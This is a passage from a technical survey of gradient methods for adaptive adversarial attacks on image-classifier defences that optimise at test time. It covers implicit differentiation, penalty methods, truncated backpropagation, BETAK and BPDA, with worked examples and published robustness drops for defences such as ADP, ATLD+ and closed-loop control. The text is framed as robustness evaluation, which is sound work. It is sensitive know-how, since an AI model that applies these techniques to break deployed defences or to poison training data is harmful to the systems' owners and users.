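If the inner objective *G* curves upwards in every direction, solving the system for *z* is the same as minimising ½*z*ᵀ*Hz* − *z*ᵀ∇ᵥ*F*, where *H* is the Hessian of *G*. The conjugate gradient method starts at *z* = 0 and moves along ∇ᵥ*F* until this function stops falling. It then chooses each new direction so that moving along it does not undo the progress made along earlier ones. Each iteration requires the product of *H* with one vector *p*, which software computes by differentiating the scalar *p*ᵀ∇ᵥ*G* with respect to *v*. This takes about one backward pass and does not require storing *H*.

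The Neumann series, an alternative to conjugate gradients, replaces the inverse with the sum η Σ (*I* − η*H*)ᵏ, cut off after some number of terms, where η is a small enough constant. It also needs only Hessian-vector products, but usually more of them. The difference depends on κ, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature of *G*. According to Shaban and colleagues, the error after *n* iterations shrinks like (1 − 1/√κ)ⁿ for conjugate gradients and (1 − 1/κ)ⁿ for the series. With κ = 100 and 20 iterations, these factors are about 0.12 and 0.82. Both methods lose their guarantees if the Hessian has directions of negative or zero curvature, as it can when the inner loop trains a neural network.

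#### Why early stopping breaks the formula

Shaban and colleagues warn of an error when a loop stops before reaching the minimum. Part of that error comes from the starting point, *v*₀. The formula does not include *v*₀, so it omits any influence the attacker still has through the starting point.

For example, suppose a purifier starts at the attacker's value *u* and overcorrects, minimising ½(*v* + 0.5*u*)² by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. The exact minimiser is −0.5*u*, so implicit differentiation gives a derivative of −0.5 however long the loop runs. The actual output after *T* steps is

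$$v_T = \big[\,0.9^T - 0.5\,(1 - 0.9^T)\,\big]\, u$$

After two steps, the true derivative is +0.715. An attacker who wants to increase *v* should therefore increase *u*, but following the implicit formula would lead them to decrease it. The true derivative only becomes negative at the eleventh step. A more accurate linear solver would not help, because the linear system in this example is already solved exactly.

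An evaluator can check for this problem before relying on the formula by confirming that ∇ᵥ*G* is close to zero at the loop's output, and that running the loop for longer, or from another starting point, hardly changes the output. If the defence passes these checks, implicit differentiation has the advantage that its memory use does not grow with the length of the loop.

#### Fixed points, warm starts and limits on the inner variable

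This approach does not require the loop to minimise anything. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) studies loops that repeat a map *v* ← Φ(*v*, *u*) until *v* stops changing. Φ must be a contraction, meaning that it reduces the distance between any two values of *v* by at least some fixed proportion. There is then exactly one fixed point, and differentiating *v* = Φ(*v*, *u*) leads to a similar linear system, with *I* minus the Jacobian of Φ in place of the Hessian. This could cover a defence that applies the same denoising network until the image stops changing, if the network is a contraction.

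Grazzi and colleagues also examine warm starts, a common way to save time by starting each run of the inner loop from the previous solution. Warm starts could help in their data-poisoning experiment, although their own method remained competitive without them. For an evaluator, a warm start is safe only when the loop converges. If the real defence takes six steps from a prescribed starting point, six steps from a different point produce a different output, so the attacker optimises against something other than the real defence.

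Limits on the inner variable change the optimality condition, because the gradient need not be zero at a boundary. Hong shows that fixed lower and upper limits on each value are easy to handle. A value at its limit stays there when *u* changes slightly, so its derivative is zero, while the remaining values follow the usual formula. The exception is a value only just at its limit, which a small change in *u* could release. The evaluator also has to check what the limits apply to. Hedge Defense changes each value of the attacker's image by at most 8/255. That change may be stuck at its limit, but the cleaned image still varies with the attacker's image because the change is added to it.

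### Penalty methods

Penalty methods dispense with the inner problem and let the attacker choose *v* as well as *u*, at a price. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, charge for any *v* at which the inner gradient is not zero. For an attacker who maximises *F*, their objective becomes

$$\max_{u \in U,\; v} \; F(u, v) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \big\| \nabla_v G(u, v) \big\|^2$$

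where γ now stands for the weight of the penalty. The algorithm takes several gradient steps in *v*, then one in *u*, and repeats this until both gradients are small. It then multiplies γ by 1.1, tightens the tolerance by a tenth, and continues. It needs Hessian-vector products but no inverse, and it stores only *N* + *M* numbers, regardless of the number of steps. Mehra and Hamm give the same memory cost for solving the implicit system approximately.

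The inverse does not appear because the optimisation over *v* does its work. Once *v* is optimal for the current *u*, the derivative of the objective with respect to *v* is zero, which means that ∇ᵥ*F* = γ∇²ᵥᵥ*G* ∇ᵥ*G*. Substituting this into the derivative with respect to *u* gives

$$\nabla_u F - \gamma \nabla^2_{uv} G\, \nabla_v G \;=\; \nabla_u F - \nabla^2_{uv} G\, \big(\nabla^2_{vv} G\big)^{-1} \nabla_v F$$

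This is the implicit formula evaluated at the attacker's chosen *v* instead of the defender's minimum. The two points coincide only as γ grows without limit. In Hong's example, with a penalty weight of 10, the best pair is *u* = 2.05 and *v* = 1.95, but the real inner loop would return *v* = 2.05 for that *u*. With a weight of 100, the best *u* is 2.005.

This gap tends to make an attack look stronger than it is, because the attacker may find a *v* that fools the classifier but that the defence would never produce. A similar problem arises when the inner problem has several minima. Mehra and Hamm point out that their method then converges to the "optimistic" solution, the inner minimum that best suits the outer objective. This is reasonable when one person controls both levels, as in tuning a training procedure, but a defender has no reason to choose the minimum that the attacker prefers.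 The penalised objective is therefore useful for finding an attack but not for computing its final score.

A zero gradient is also a weaker requirement than a minimum, since it holds at maxima and saddle points too. Another version, which Hong attributes to Shen and Chen (2023), instead penalises the amount by which *G*(*u*, *v*) exceeds its lowest possible value. This handles constraints and multiple minima better, but the attacker must estimate that lowest value, which means solving the inner problem again. *On Second-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (2026) warns more generally that a point where a penalised objective stops improving may not be one where the original bilevel objective does. An attack can therefore stall there even though a better input is available.

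### What each family assumes

Surveys of bilevel optimisation group these methods similarly but name them differently. Liu and colleagues call differentiating through the steps "explicit gradient" and using the optimality condition "implicit gradient". Later papers often call the first iterative differentiation (ITD) and the second approximate implicit differentiation (AID). *Fully First-Order Algorithms for Online Bilevel Optimization* (2026) classes both as hypergradient methods, and adds penalty methods and methods that estimate the hypergradient from function values alone. The last kind treat the defence as a black box, as Square Attack does. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) uses implicit differentiation because unrolling often runs out of memory and gradient-free methods work poorly with many variables.

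The surveys mostly concern problems that are better behaved than a typical defence. *An Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2023 survey, concentrates on a class of tractable problems. Liu and colleagues emphasise that both the explicit and the implicit methods they review require the inner problem to have a single solution for every *u*. Otherwise *v*\*(*u*) is not a function, so it cannot be differentiated.

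For an evaluator, this assumption matters less with unrolling than with the other methods. An algorithm with a fixed starting point and fixed random draws returns one output, even if the inner objective has many minima. Unrolling differentiates that output, so it needs only differentiable steps. Implicit differentiation needs convergence and an invertible Hessian. It is also harder to apply at scale when there are constraints, since *A Single-Loop First-Order Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) finds that the implicit methods for linearly constrained problems have to compute the Hessian itself. Penalty methods can handle constraints and multiple minima, but they assume that the defender finds an exact minimum, which a purifier that runs for two or twenty steps does not.

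Reverse mode is therefore the natural first choice against defences that optimise at test time, with checkpointing if memory runs short. The other methods become attractive when the inner loop actually converges or is too long to backpropagate through.

| Inner loop | Example | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few smooth steps | DENT+, with six updates | Reverse mode | The software may drop the second derivatives |
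| More steps, or a large network in every step | Purification by a diffusion model | Reverse mode with checkpointing | Twice the time; recomputation must repeat the random draws |
| Smooth steps, with an attacker who controls a few numbers | A change of angle or brightness | Forward mode | Time and memory grow with each number the attacker controls |
| Runs until it reaches a single smooth minimum | Training a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights | Implicit differentiation with conjugate gradients | Wrong gradients if the loop stops early |
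| Repeats a contraction until the output settles | A denoiser applied until the image stops changing | Implicit differentiation of the fixed point | The map may not be a contraction |
| Converges, but with constraints or several minima | Poisoning a model with constrained weights | Penalty on the excess of *G* over its minimum | The search may assume a response the defender would not give |
| Tens of thousands of updates without convergence | DANN, retrained for each batch | Checkpointing, or truncation if its error is acceptable | Each exact gradient costs more than two training runs |
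| Sign steps, or other steps without a useful derivative | Hedge Defense | A substitute gradient or a gradient-free search | Reverse mode returns a gradient that ignores the defender's response |

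## Truncating the backward pass

Truncated backpropagation runs the defender's loop forward in full but backpropagates through only the last *K* of its *T* steps. Checkpointing can save about as much memory and still gives the exact gradient, so the main advantage of truncation is speed. In *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) estimate that a backward step takes three to four times as much computation as a forward step. At the lower figure, the exact gradient through a 100-step loop takes as much computation as 400 forward steps, or 500 with checkpointing, while a gradient through the last ten steps takes as much as 130. Truncation introduces an error whose size depends on the curvature of the inner objective and on where the attacker's input enters the loop.

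### The K-step formula

Reverse mode starts at the end of the loop and adds up the attacker's influence step by step. Shaban and colleagues stop after *K* steps and use the sum as it stands:

$$h_{T-K} = \nabla_u F + \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} B_{T-j}\, \big(A_{T-j+1} \cdots A_T\big)\, \nabla_v F$$

Here *j* counts steps back from the end of the loop, and the full hypergradient continues the same sum to *j* = *T*. Truncation leaves out the attacker's influence through the starting point and the first *T* − *K* steps. With *K* = 1 the sum is *B*_T∇ᵥ*F*, which needs none of the *A* matrices. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) calls this case Jacobian-free backpropagation. With *K* = 0 only the direct effect of *u* on *F* remains.

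The omitted terms are small if the loop forgets its past. An influence that enters at step *t* passes through *T* − *t* matrices *A* before it reaches the output, and near a minimum each of them shrinks it. Suppose the loop is gradient descent with step size γ and converges, so that *A* and *B* settle at fixed values *A*_∞ and *B*_∞. Shaban and colleagues show that the contributions then form a geometric series:

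$$B_\infty \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A_\infty^k = -\nabla^2_{uv} G\, \big(\nabla^2_{vv} G\big)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the matrix from implicit differentiation. Truncation replaces the matrix inverse with the first *K* terms of its Neumann series, from *k* = 0 to *K* − 1. Unlike the implicit formula, truncation does not require the loop to converge, because a large enough *K* gives the exact derivative of the loop's actual output.

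### How fast the error shrinks

The bound of Shaban and colleagues applies to gradient descent on an inner objective that is strongly convex, which means that its curvature is at least some α > 0 in every direction. If the curvature never exceeds β and the step size γ is at most 1/β, then

$$\Big\| h_{T-K} - \frac{dF}{du} \Big\| \;\le\; \frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)^K}{\gamma\alpha}\; \|\nabla_v F\|\; M_B$$

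where *M*_B is the largest norm of any *B*ₜ in the omitted part. Every omitted term has to pass through the *K* steps that remain, and each of these shrinks it by at least the factor 1 − γα. Dividing by γα accounts for the sum of all the omitted terms.

A neural network's objective is rarely strongly convex everywhere, so Shaban and colleagues give a second bound for loops where it is strongly convex only around the last steps. This bound replaces 1/(γα) with 2^(T−K+1), because each earlier step might double an influence instead of shrinking it. For *T* = 100 and *K* = 10, this factor is about 2.5 × 10²⁷. The error still falls exponentially in *K*, but the bound is useful only if *K* is close to *T*.

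An attacker cares where the outer search ends up. If the error in the truncated hypergradient never exceeds ε and the outer step sizes shrink like 1/√τ at iteration τ, the squared norm of the true hypergradient falls to roughly the order of ε on average. Under strong convexity, a *K* proportional to log(1/ε) is enough.

A stronger theorem says that the search reaches an exact stationary point, where the true hypergradient is zero, for any *K* from 1 upwards. The reason is that under its conditions the truncated gradient always has a positive inner product with the true one, so a small enough step along it still improves the outer objective. Besides the earlier assumptions, the theorem requires the following:

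- The inner objective has continuous second derivatives, the loop is long enough and its step size is small enough.
- The outer problem involves no random sampling.
- Near the end of the loop, *B*ₜ has full column rank, so the attacker can push the inner variable in every direction.
- The direct effect of *u* on *F* does not work strongly against the effect through the loop.

The rank condition requires at least as many free numbers in *u* as in *v*. It can hold for a purifier, because the cleaned image is the same size as the attacker's. It cannot hold for a poisoner who alters 50 CIFAR-10 images to attack a network with ten million parameters, because those images contain only 153,600 values.

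### A two-pixel example

The following calculation is original and does not come from any of the papers. A purifier rebuilds an image *z* of two pixels from a blank start, *z* = 0, by pulling it towards the attacker's image *x*:

$$z \leftarrow z - H(z - x), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.275 & 0.225 \\ 0.225 & 0.275 \end{pmatrix}$$

The loop's convergence speed depends on how the two pixels change relative to each other. When both change by the same amount in the same direction, the curvature is 0.5 and each step closes half of the remaining gap. When they change by equal amounts in opposite directions, the curvature is only 0.05 and each step closes a twentieth of the gap.

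Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss at the result is *g* = (3, −1). Here *B* = *H* and *A* = *I* − *H*, so the *K*-step formula gives

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} H (I-H)^j g = \big[ I - (I-H)^K \big]\, g$$

As the loop gets longer, *z* approaches *x*, so the full gradient approaches *g*. The table shows how much of each pattern the truncated gradient recovers.

| *K* | Share of the "same direction" pattern | Share of the "opposite directions" pattern | Truncated gradient |
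|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | (0.60, 0.40) |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | (1.42, 0.52) |
| 13 | almost 100% | 49% | (1.97, 0.03) |
| 14 | almost 100% | 51% | (2.02, −0.02) |
| 45 | almost 100% | 90% | (2.80, −0.80) |
| Full, long loop | 100% | 100% | (3, −1) |

The second entry has the wrong sign until *K* = 14. Truncation recovers steep directions almost at once and shallow ones slowly, so it can badly distort the gradient's direction as well as its length. The theoretical bound is very loose here. It stays above the gradient's length until *K* = 45, when the actual error is about 9 per cent.

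The attack can still work when a sign is wrong. In the maximum norm, PGD moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's gradient. With *K* = 1 it raises both pixels, and the loss grows at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2. With the correct signs the rate would be 3 + 1 = 4, so the truncated attack increases the loss at half the best rate.

With other numbers, a PGD step based on the one-step gradient can lower the classifier's loss. If *H* instead has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), and *g* = (1, −1.5), the one-step gradient is (0.2, 0.05). A small step along this gradient raises the loss, in line with the theorem. But PGD keeps only the signs and raises both pixels equally, which changes the loss at a rate of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The convergence results assume plain gradient steps without a perturbation limit, so they do not cover an attack that takes sign steps.

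### When the attacker's input also acts directly

The condition on direct effects matters because *u* affects *F* both directly and through the loop. Truncation keeps the direct term of the gradient in full but drops part of the term that passes through the loop, which changes the balance between them.

Shaban and colleagues prove that truncation can stop the search from converging to the correct answer. In their counterexample, the inner loop minimises ½(*v* − *u*)² by gradient descent from a constant start, and the outer problem minimises ½*v*² plus a separate function of *u*. They choose that function so that the truncated gradient is nonzero at every true stationary point. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct answer even if it starts there.

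For instance, let the extra function be ½(*u* − 1)², with a step size of 0.1 and a long inner loop. The loop then returns *v* = *u*, and the best choice is *u* = 0.5. With *K* = 1, the gradient includes only a tenth of the loop's effect, and the search settles at *u* = 0.91. With *K* = 10 it settles at 0.61, and with *K* = 20 at 0.53. More outer iterations would not remove this error, because it depends only on *K*.

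Shaban and colleagues saw the same thing in a two-dimensional test problem with a 100-step inner loop. When the outer objective depended only on the loop's output, one-step truncation always gave a direction that improved the objective, and the search converged to the exact answer. When they added a term that depended directly on the outer variable, the one-step gradient sometimes pointed the wrong way, and the search ended at a worse point. Increasing *K* quickly reduced the error.

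An evaluator can tell whether a direct term exists by writing out the problem. Ordinary poisoning has none, and neither does a purifier whose state is the cleaned image, if the classifier receives no other input. DENT+ has one, so truncating the backward pass through its six updates could bias the attack, and it would save little.

### What happened in experiments

Shaban and colleagues compared truncated and full gradients on three tasks small enough to compute the full gradient. None is an attack, but the first resembles poisoning in reverse. Half of the 5,000 handwritten digits in the training set had wrong labels, and the outer problem was to learn a weight for each digit so that a linear classifier would do well on correctly labelled validation images. In the second task, the outer problem was to learn how similar several small image-recognition tasks were, so that their models could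 share information. In the third, it was to learn how to train a network on a single example per class, using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

| Task | Inner steps | *K* = 1 | *K* = 5 (Omniglot: 10) | *K* = 25 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, test accuracy | 100 | 87.50% | 88.05% | 88.12% | 88.33% |
| Related tasks, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 61.11% | 61.33% | 61.31% | 61.28% |
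| Related tasks, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 34.37% | 34.34% | 34.51% | 34.70% |
| One example per class, Omniglot | 50 | 95.6% | 96.3% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

The differences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are within the reported spread over ten trials. On Omniglot, an outer iteration took 0.4 seconds with *K* = 1, 0.7 with *K* = 10 and 2.2 with the full gradient. With 15,000 outer iterations instead of 5,000, *K* = 10 reached 97.8 per cent in slightly less total time than 5,000 iterations with the full gradient. This is the best argument for truncation in an attack, where the evaluator could spend the saved time on more PGD steps or random starts.

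The gradients looked worse than the accuracies. On the task with wrong labels, the search converged to points where the true hypergradient was not zero, and the hypergradient at those points shrank only slowly as *K* increased. That problem meets every condition for exact convergence except the rank condition, since changing 5,000 example weights cannot move 7,850 classifier weights in every direction. The one-step gradient sometimes pointed against the true one on CIFAR-100 but never did on Omniglot, even though the outer objective on Omniglot has a direct term.

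The Omniglot experiment also tested the exponential bound. The error fell exponentially with *K* when the inner objective included a penalty keeping the network's weights close to learned reference values, but not when Shaban and colleagues removed the penalty. An evaluator can therefore expect truncation to work better against a purifier that penalises distance from a reference image than against one that follows a neural network's score without such a penalty.

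These results may not transfer to attacks. Many training settings give nearly the same test accuracy, so a biased search can settle on different settings with little or no loss of accuracy. An attacker has to cross a decision boundary within a tight perturbation limit, and when the boundary lies close to that limit, a few wrong gradient signs may decide whether the attack succeeds.

### Purifiers that start from the attacker's image

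Many purifiers start from the image they receive and improve it by gradient descent. For these purifiers, the result of truncation depends on how the evaluator writes the loop. The derivation below is also original.

Suppose the purifier takes *T* gradient steps of size γ on a purifying loss *R*, which is low for natural-looking images. Let *H* be the Hessian of *R*, treated as constant, and let *g* be the gradient of the classifier's loss at the cleaned image. The true hypergradient is (*I* − γ*H*)ᵀ*g*, where the exponent is the number of steps, not a transpose.

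The obvious notation takes the image itself as the state:

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \gamma \nabla R(z_t)$$

The attacker's image *x* enters only at the start, so *B*₀ is the identity, every later *B* is zero, and there is no direct term. The truncated sum omits *B*₀, so it is exactly zero for every *K* from 1 to *T*.

In code, the same thing happens when the evaluator cuts the computation graph before the last *K* steps. Depending on the implementation, the software either stops with an error or returns a gradient of zeros. In the latter case, PGD steps by the sign of zero, which is zero, so it never leaves its random starting point. The evaluator then measures accuracy under random noise, which is usually high, and may mistake it for robustness.

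Alternatively, the state can be the correction δ that the purifier adds to *x*:

$$\delta_0 = 0, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \gamma \nabla R(x + \delta_t)$$

This produces the same images at every step. But now *x* appears in each update, with *B* = −γ*H* and *A* = *I* − γ*H*, and the classifier sees *x* + δ_T, which adds a direct term *g*. The *K*-step formula becomes

$$h_{T-K} = g - \gamma H \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (I-\gamma H)^j g = (I - \gamma H)^K g$$

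With *K* = *T* this is the true gradient. With *K* = 0 it is *g*, the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, which BPDA also gives when it approximates the purifier by the identity. If the curvature varies, the power becomes a product of the matrices from the last *K* steps.

Even a small *K* can help, because the steep directions that the purifier cleans most thoroughly are also the first to disappear from the truncated gradient as *K* grows. In the two-pixel example with the first matrix *H*, a step size of 1, twenty steps and *g* = (3, 1), the purifier removes almost all of a change that the two pixels share but leaves 36 per cent of a change in opposite directions. The true gradient is therefore about (0.36, −0.36). With *K* = 0, a sign step raises both pixels together, and the purifier erases nearly all of that change. With *K* = 1, the gradient is (1.95, 0.05), and its second component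 still has the wrong sign. With *K* = 2, it is (1.40, −0.40), which gives the best sign step.

The theorem on exact convergence does not cover this formulation, because the loop's contribution opposes the direct term and nearly cancels it in the steep directions. Still, with constant curvature and a step size below 1/β, the truncated gradient always has a positive inner product with the true one, so the condition on direct effects is sufficient but not necessary. With varying curvature this is not guaranteed, so an evaluator should compare a few truncated gradients with full ones.

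### BETAK drops the last steps instead

BETAK (bilevel transfer attack), introduced by Liu, Gao and colleagues in *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (2024), truncates at the other end. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial image on a surrogate model they own, hoping the image also fools an unknown victim model. The attacker runs both loops in BETAK. The inner loop attacks the surrogate from a starting perturbation δ, and the outer loop adjusts δ so that the result also fools one or more known "pseudo-victims", which stand in for the unknown victim.

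The outer variable enters only as a starting point, as in the purifier whose state is the image, so keeping the last few steps would return zero. BETAK keeps the first steps. It runs all *T* inner steps, producing perturbations φ₁(δ) to φ_T(δ), and finds the one that does worst against the pseudo-victims:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_{1 \le k \le T} \; L_{\text{pseudo-victim}}\big(\phi_k(\delta)\big)$$

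It then backpropagates from that step to the start and discards everything after it. The outer loop is therefore meant to raise the lowest point along the whole path. Liu and colleagues argue that this ensures convergence to a stationary point even though the surrogate's loss is not convex. They also leave out the sign operation in the inner steps because it would remove the second-order information the method relies on.

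The *K*-step formula approximates the gradient of the loss at the end of the loop, which is the right objective. BETAK differentiates fully through the steps it keeps, but it may differentiate the loss at an earlier step instead.

Liu and colleagues tested BETAK on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using a ResNet-50 network as surrogate and two Inception-type networks as pseudo-victims. With PGD as the base attack, BETAK fooled DenseNet, one of seven unseen victims, on 74.68 per cent of images, compared with 70.70 per cent for the strongest earlier method. On a robustly trained Inception-ResNet, the figures were 17.60 and 12.40 per cent. The paper's headline gain of 53.41 per cent on that network is relative, a rise from 18.20 to 27.92 per cent with a different base attack. Some of the improvement may come from the two pseudo-victims, which the earlier methods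 did not use.

An ablation compares the attack with and without truncation. With ten inner steps, truncation made little difference to the success rate. With twenty steps and no truncation, the attack did worse on some victims than it had with ten. Twenty steps with truncation gave the highest success rates. Its backward pass also took less time than that of ten steps without truncation, though the timings cover only the first ten batches. The results suggest that a longer inner loop helps this attack only if the gradient is not propagated through all of it.

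### Cutting the objective short

An attacker can also save time by shortening the forward loop as well as the backward pass. Croce and colleagues did this with Hedge Defense, searching against five inner steps of a defence that runs twenty, and the poisoning attack MetaPoison does it by unrolling only a few training steps. Truncated backpropagation still evaluates the loss at the true end of the loop, but an attacker who shortens the loop is optimising a different loss.

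In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found that learning rates tuned to give the best result after a few training steps were far too small for much longer training. In steep directions, noise in the gradients makes the weights bounce around, and a lower learning rate reduces this immediately. Progress in shallow directions needs a high learning rate over many steps, so the benefits of a high rate don't appear within a short horizon.

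Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a noisy quadratic problem with 1,000 dimensions. Choosing the learning rate and momentum to minimise the loss one step ahead gave a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. Choosing the whole schedule to minimise the loss at step 250 gave 4.25, and the best constant setting gave 42.19. When they removed the noise, the one-step choice matched the long-term one. The one-step choice is also optimal, at least without momentum, when all directions have the same curvature and noise, so the bias requires both noise and unequal curvature.

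The same bias appeared in neural networks. After 20,000 steps of training on handwritten digits, a small network's training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule tuned over 100 steps than with one tuned over all 20,000. The differences in classification error were smaller. Wu and colleagues also tried to remove the noise by using the same batch of data for every step of a five-step lookahead, but the resulting learning rates were so high that training became unstable.

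The result is more relevant to poisoning than to purification. A purifier that makes no random draws has no noise of this kind, although the two-pixel example shows that truncation neglects shallow directions even without noise. Training on random batches is noisy, so a poisoner who looks only a few updates ahead may favour changes to the data that act quickly and then fade. Wu and colleagues studied learning rates rather than altered images, so poisoning experiments would have to confirm this plausible extension of their result.

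A longer horizon does not always improve results. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compares short-horizon tuning with differentiation through an entire training run, which had to be shortened to 200 or 1,000 steps to make this feasible. The full horizon gave substantially better results on small tabular datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The paper suggests that on harder problems the search gets stuck in local optima of similar quality whichever gradient it uses.

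In reinforcement learning experiments, *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) found that long truncation lengths led to high variance and short ones to more bias. An evaluator may face the same tradeoff against a defence that draws random numbers at every step. Backpropagating through more steps gives a gradient that is closer to the true gradient on average, but it may take more EOT samples to get a stable estimate.

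### When unrolling further makes the gradient worse

Truncation can even improve the gradient under some conditions. Mehmood and colleagues study the curse of unrolling, which Scieur and colleagues named earlier. As an inner loop converges, the distance to the exact solution falls steadily, but the error of the unrolled derivative may grow before it falls. The early steps cause this because the loop computes their Jacobians far from the solution, where the derivatives of the update differ from those at the solution.

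Their analysis assumes that each step shrinks distances by at least a factor ρ < 1. For a loop of *T* steps in which the evaluator differentiates only the last *K*, their bound becomes

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \rho^K E_0 + K \rho^{\,T-1}\, \Gamma\, e_0$$

*E*₀ is the error of the derivative before any differentiated step, *e*₀ is the initial distance from the solution, and Γ measures how quickly the derivatives of the update change from point to point. Increasing *K* shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, so the best *K* may be smaller than *T*. In the two-pixel example, Γ is zero because both Jacobians are constant, so differentiating more steps always helps.

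In their setting the evaluator can lengthen the inner loop. If they differentiate through 400 steps instead of 500, they can run 800 forward steps with the same total compute, which brings the loop much closer to its solution. An attacker cannot do this when the defence runs for a fixed number of steps, because a longer loop would be a different defence.

A more basic difference is that Mehmood and colleagues measure error against the derivative of the exact solution, whereas the attacker wants the derivative of what the defence returns. If the defence stops after twenty steps, unrolling all twenty gives the correct derivative by definition, even if it is far from the derivative at the minimum. The curse matters only when the real defence runs until it converges and the evaluator unrolls a shorter version of it.

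The theory does not supply a usable value of *K* either. Mehmood and colleagues can compute the *K* that minimises their bound, but they point out that it minimises only a bound, that the bound's constants are usually unknown and that its assumptions may fail in practice. They recommend choosing the cut-off by rules of thumb. For an attack, a sensible rule is to compute the full gradient on a few images, with checkpointing if necessary, and count how many of its signs the truncated gradient matches. The evaluator can then increase *K* until the attack's success rate on the unmodified defence stops rising.

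## Replacing the gradient when the inner loop resists it

Truncated backpropagation still needs useful derivatives from the steps it keeps, and sign steps have none. A projection blocks the gradient of any value it clips. Some defences run their loop several times and keep the best result, and that choice has no useful derivative either. A long loop may return a gradient too small to follow even if every step is smooth. In these cases, the evaluator has to replace the gradient or search without one.

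Croce and colleagues used most of the available substitutes for the gradient in their 2022 study of nine test-time defences, nearly always on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. No substitute worked best against every defence.

### Running the real defence forward and a stand-in backward

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real defence in the forward pass and a differentiable stand-in in the backward pass. The simplest stand-in is the identity. If a purifier *g* returns an image close to the one it receives, the attacker uses

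$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

In practice, the attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified one.

An approximate derivative can be more useful to an attacker than the exact one. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest hundredth. The exact derivative of the rounding is zero wherever it exists, so PGD can't make progress. Over several hundredths, however, the output rises on average as fast as the input, so the attacker can use the derivative of the identity function, which is 1, instead.

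However, using the identity assumes that the purifier passes on every change in full, which the overcorrecting purifier described earlier does not do. The identity gives a derivative of +1 however long the loop runs, but the true derivative turns negative at the eleventh step, and from then on BPDA pushes the input in the wrong direction. Even when the direction is roughly right, Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. Croce and colleagues add that the identity can be a weaker approximation when the loop has many iterations.

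The general form of BPDA can use any differentiable function that resembles the difficult part of the defence, such as a network trained to imitate it. This function should replace that part only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and became many times less effective against another.

#### Closed-loop control: from 34.5 to 5.6 per cent

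Closed-loop control uses gradient descent to choose corrections that move each layer's activations closer to a simpler set of patterns learned from training images. Chen, Li and Zhang reported a robust accuracy of 50 per cent at a limit of 2/255 but only 11 per cent at 8/255, so Croce and colleagues concentrated on the smaller limit.

No trained models were available, so they trained a small classifier and repeated the original test, which attacks the undefended network with 20 steps of PGD and then passes the resulting images to the defence. The undefended network scored zero and the defended network scored 34.5 per cent.

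The adaptive attack ran the defence's loop on each candidate image, held the resulting corrections fixed, and differentiated the network's final pass with the corrections in place. Although this gradient omits how the corrections change with the image, 20 steps of PGD with it reduced robust accuracy to 9.5 per cent, and 100 iterations of APGD to 5.6 per cent. Most of the fall therefore came from including the corrections in the gradient, and little from APGD's better search. The reproduction's robust accuracy started below the published 50 per cent, but every attack ran on the same network, so the comparison between attacks still holds.

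#### ADP: from 69.71 to 33.7 per cent

BPDA can also make a defence look stronger than it is if the evaluator uses it where the real gradient is available. Yoon, Hwang and Lee proposed adaptive denoising purification (ADP) in 2021. It adds random noise to ten copies of an image, moves each copy ten times in a direction computed by a denoising network, and averages the classifier's probabilities over the copies. ADP had a robust accuracy of 69.71 per cent under the strongest attack its inventors tried, which used PGD with EOT and replaced the purifier with the identity in the backward pass.

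Croce and colleagues pointed out that an attack on ADP needs no stand-in gradient. Each purifying step is an ordinary forward pass through a network, so standard software can differentiate the whole loop. They ran ten steps of APGD, averaging 200 gradients at each step to reduce the noise, and measured an accuracy of 33.7 per cent. They left the calculation of the purifier's step size out of the gradient, and including it did not strengthen the attack. Their attack also used APGD instead of PGD, so the change of gradient may not explain the whole 36-point fall in accuracy. On static models, however, switching from PGD to APGD lowers accuracy by less than a point on average.

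ATLD+, a 2021 defence by Qian and colleagues, is a simpler example. It takes a single step to make an image look unattacked to a discriminator, then classifies the result. They tested it with attack images computed on other networks and reported 65.07 per cent robust accuracy. The only change Croce and colleagues made to the defence's code was to let gradients flow through that step. APGD with 100 restarts then reduced robust accuracy to 12.6 per cent.

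#### Searching only among images the loop leaves alone

Reparameterisation, as Athalye and colleagues call it, is another remedy for vanishing and exploding gradients. The attacker finds a differentiable function *h* whose outputs the purifier *g* leaves unchanged, so that *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), and searches over *z* instead of *x*. Since *f*(*g*(*h*(*z*))) = *f*(*h*(*z*)), the attacker no longer has to differentiate through the loop. If the purifier replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, *h* can be that generative network.

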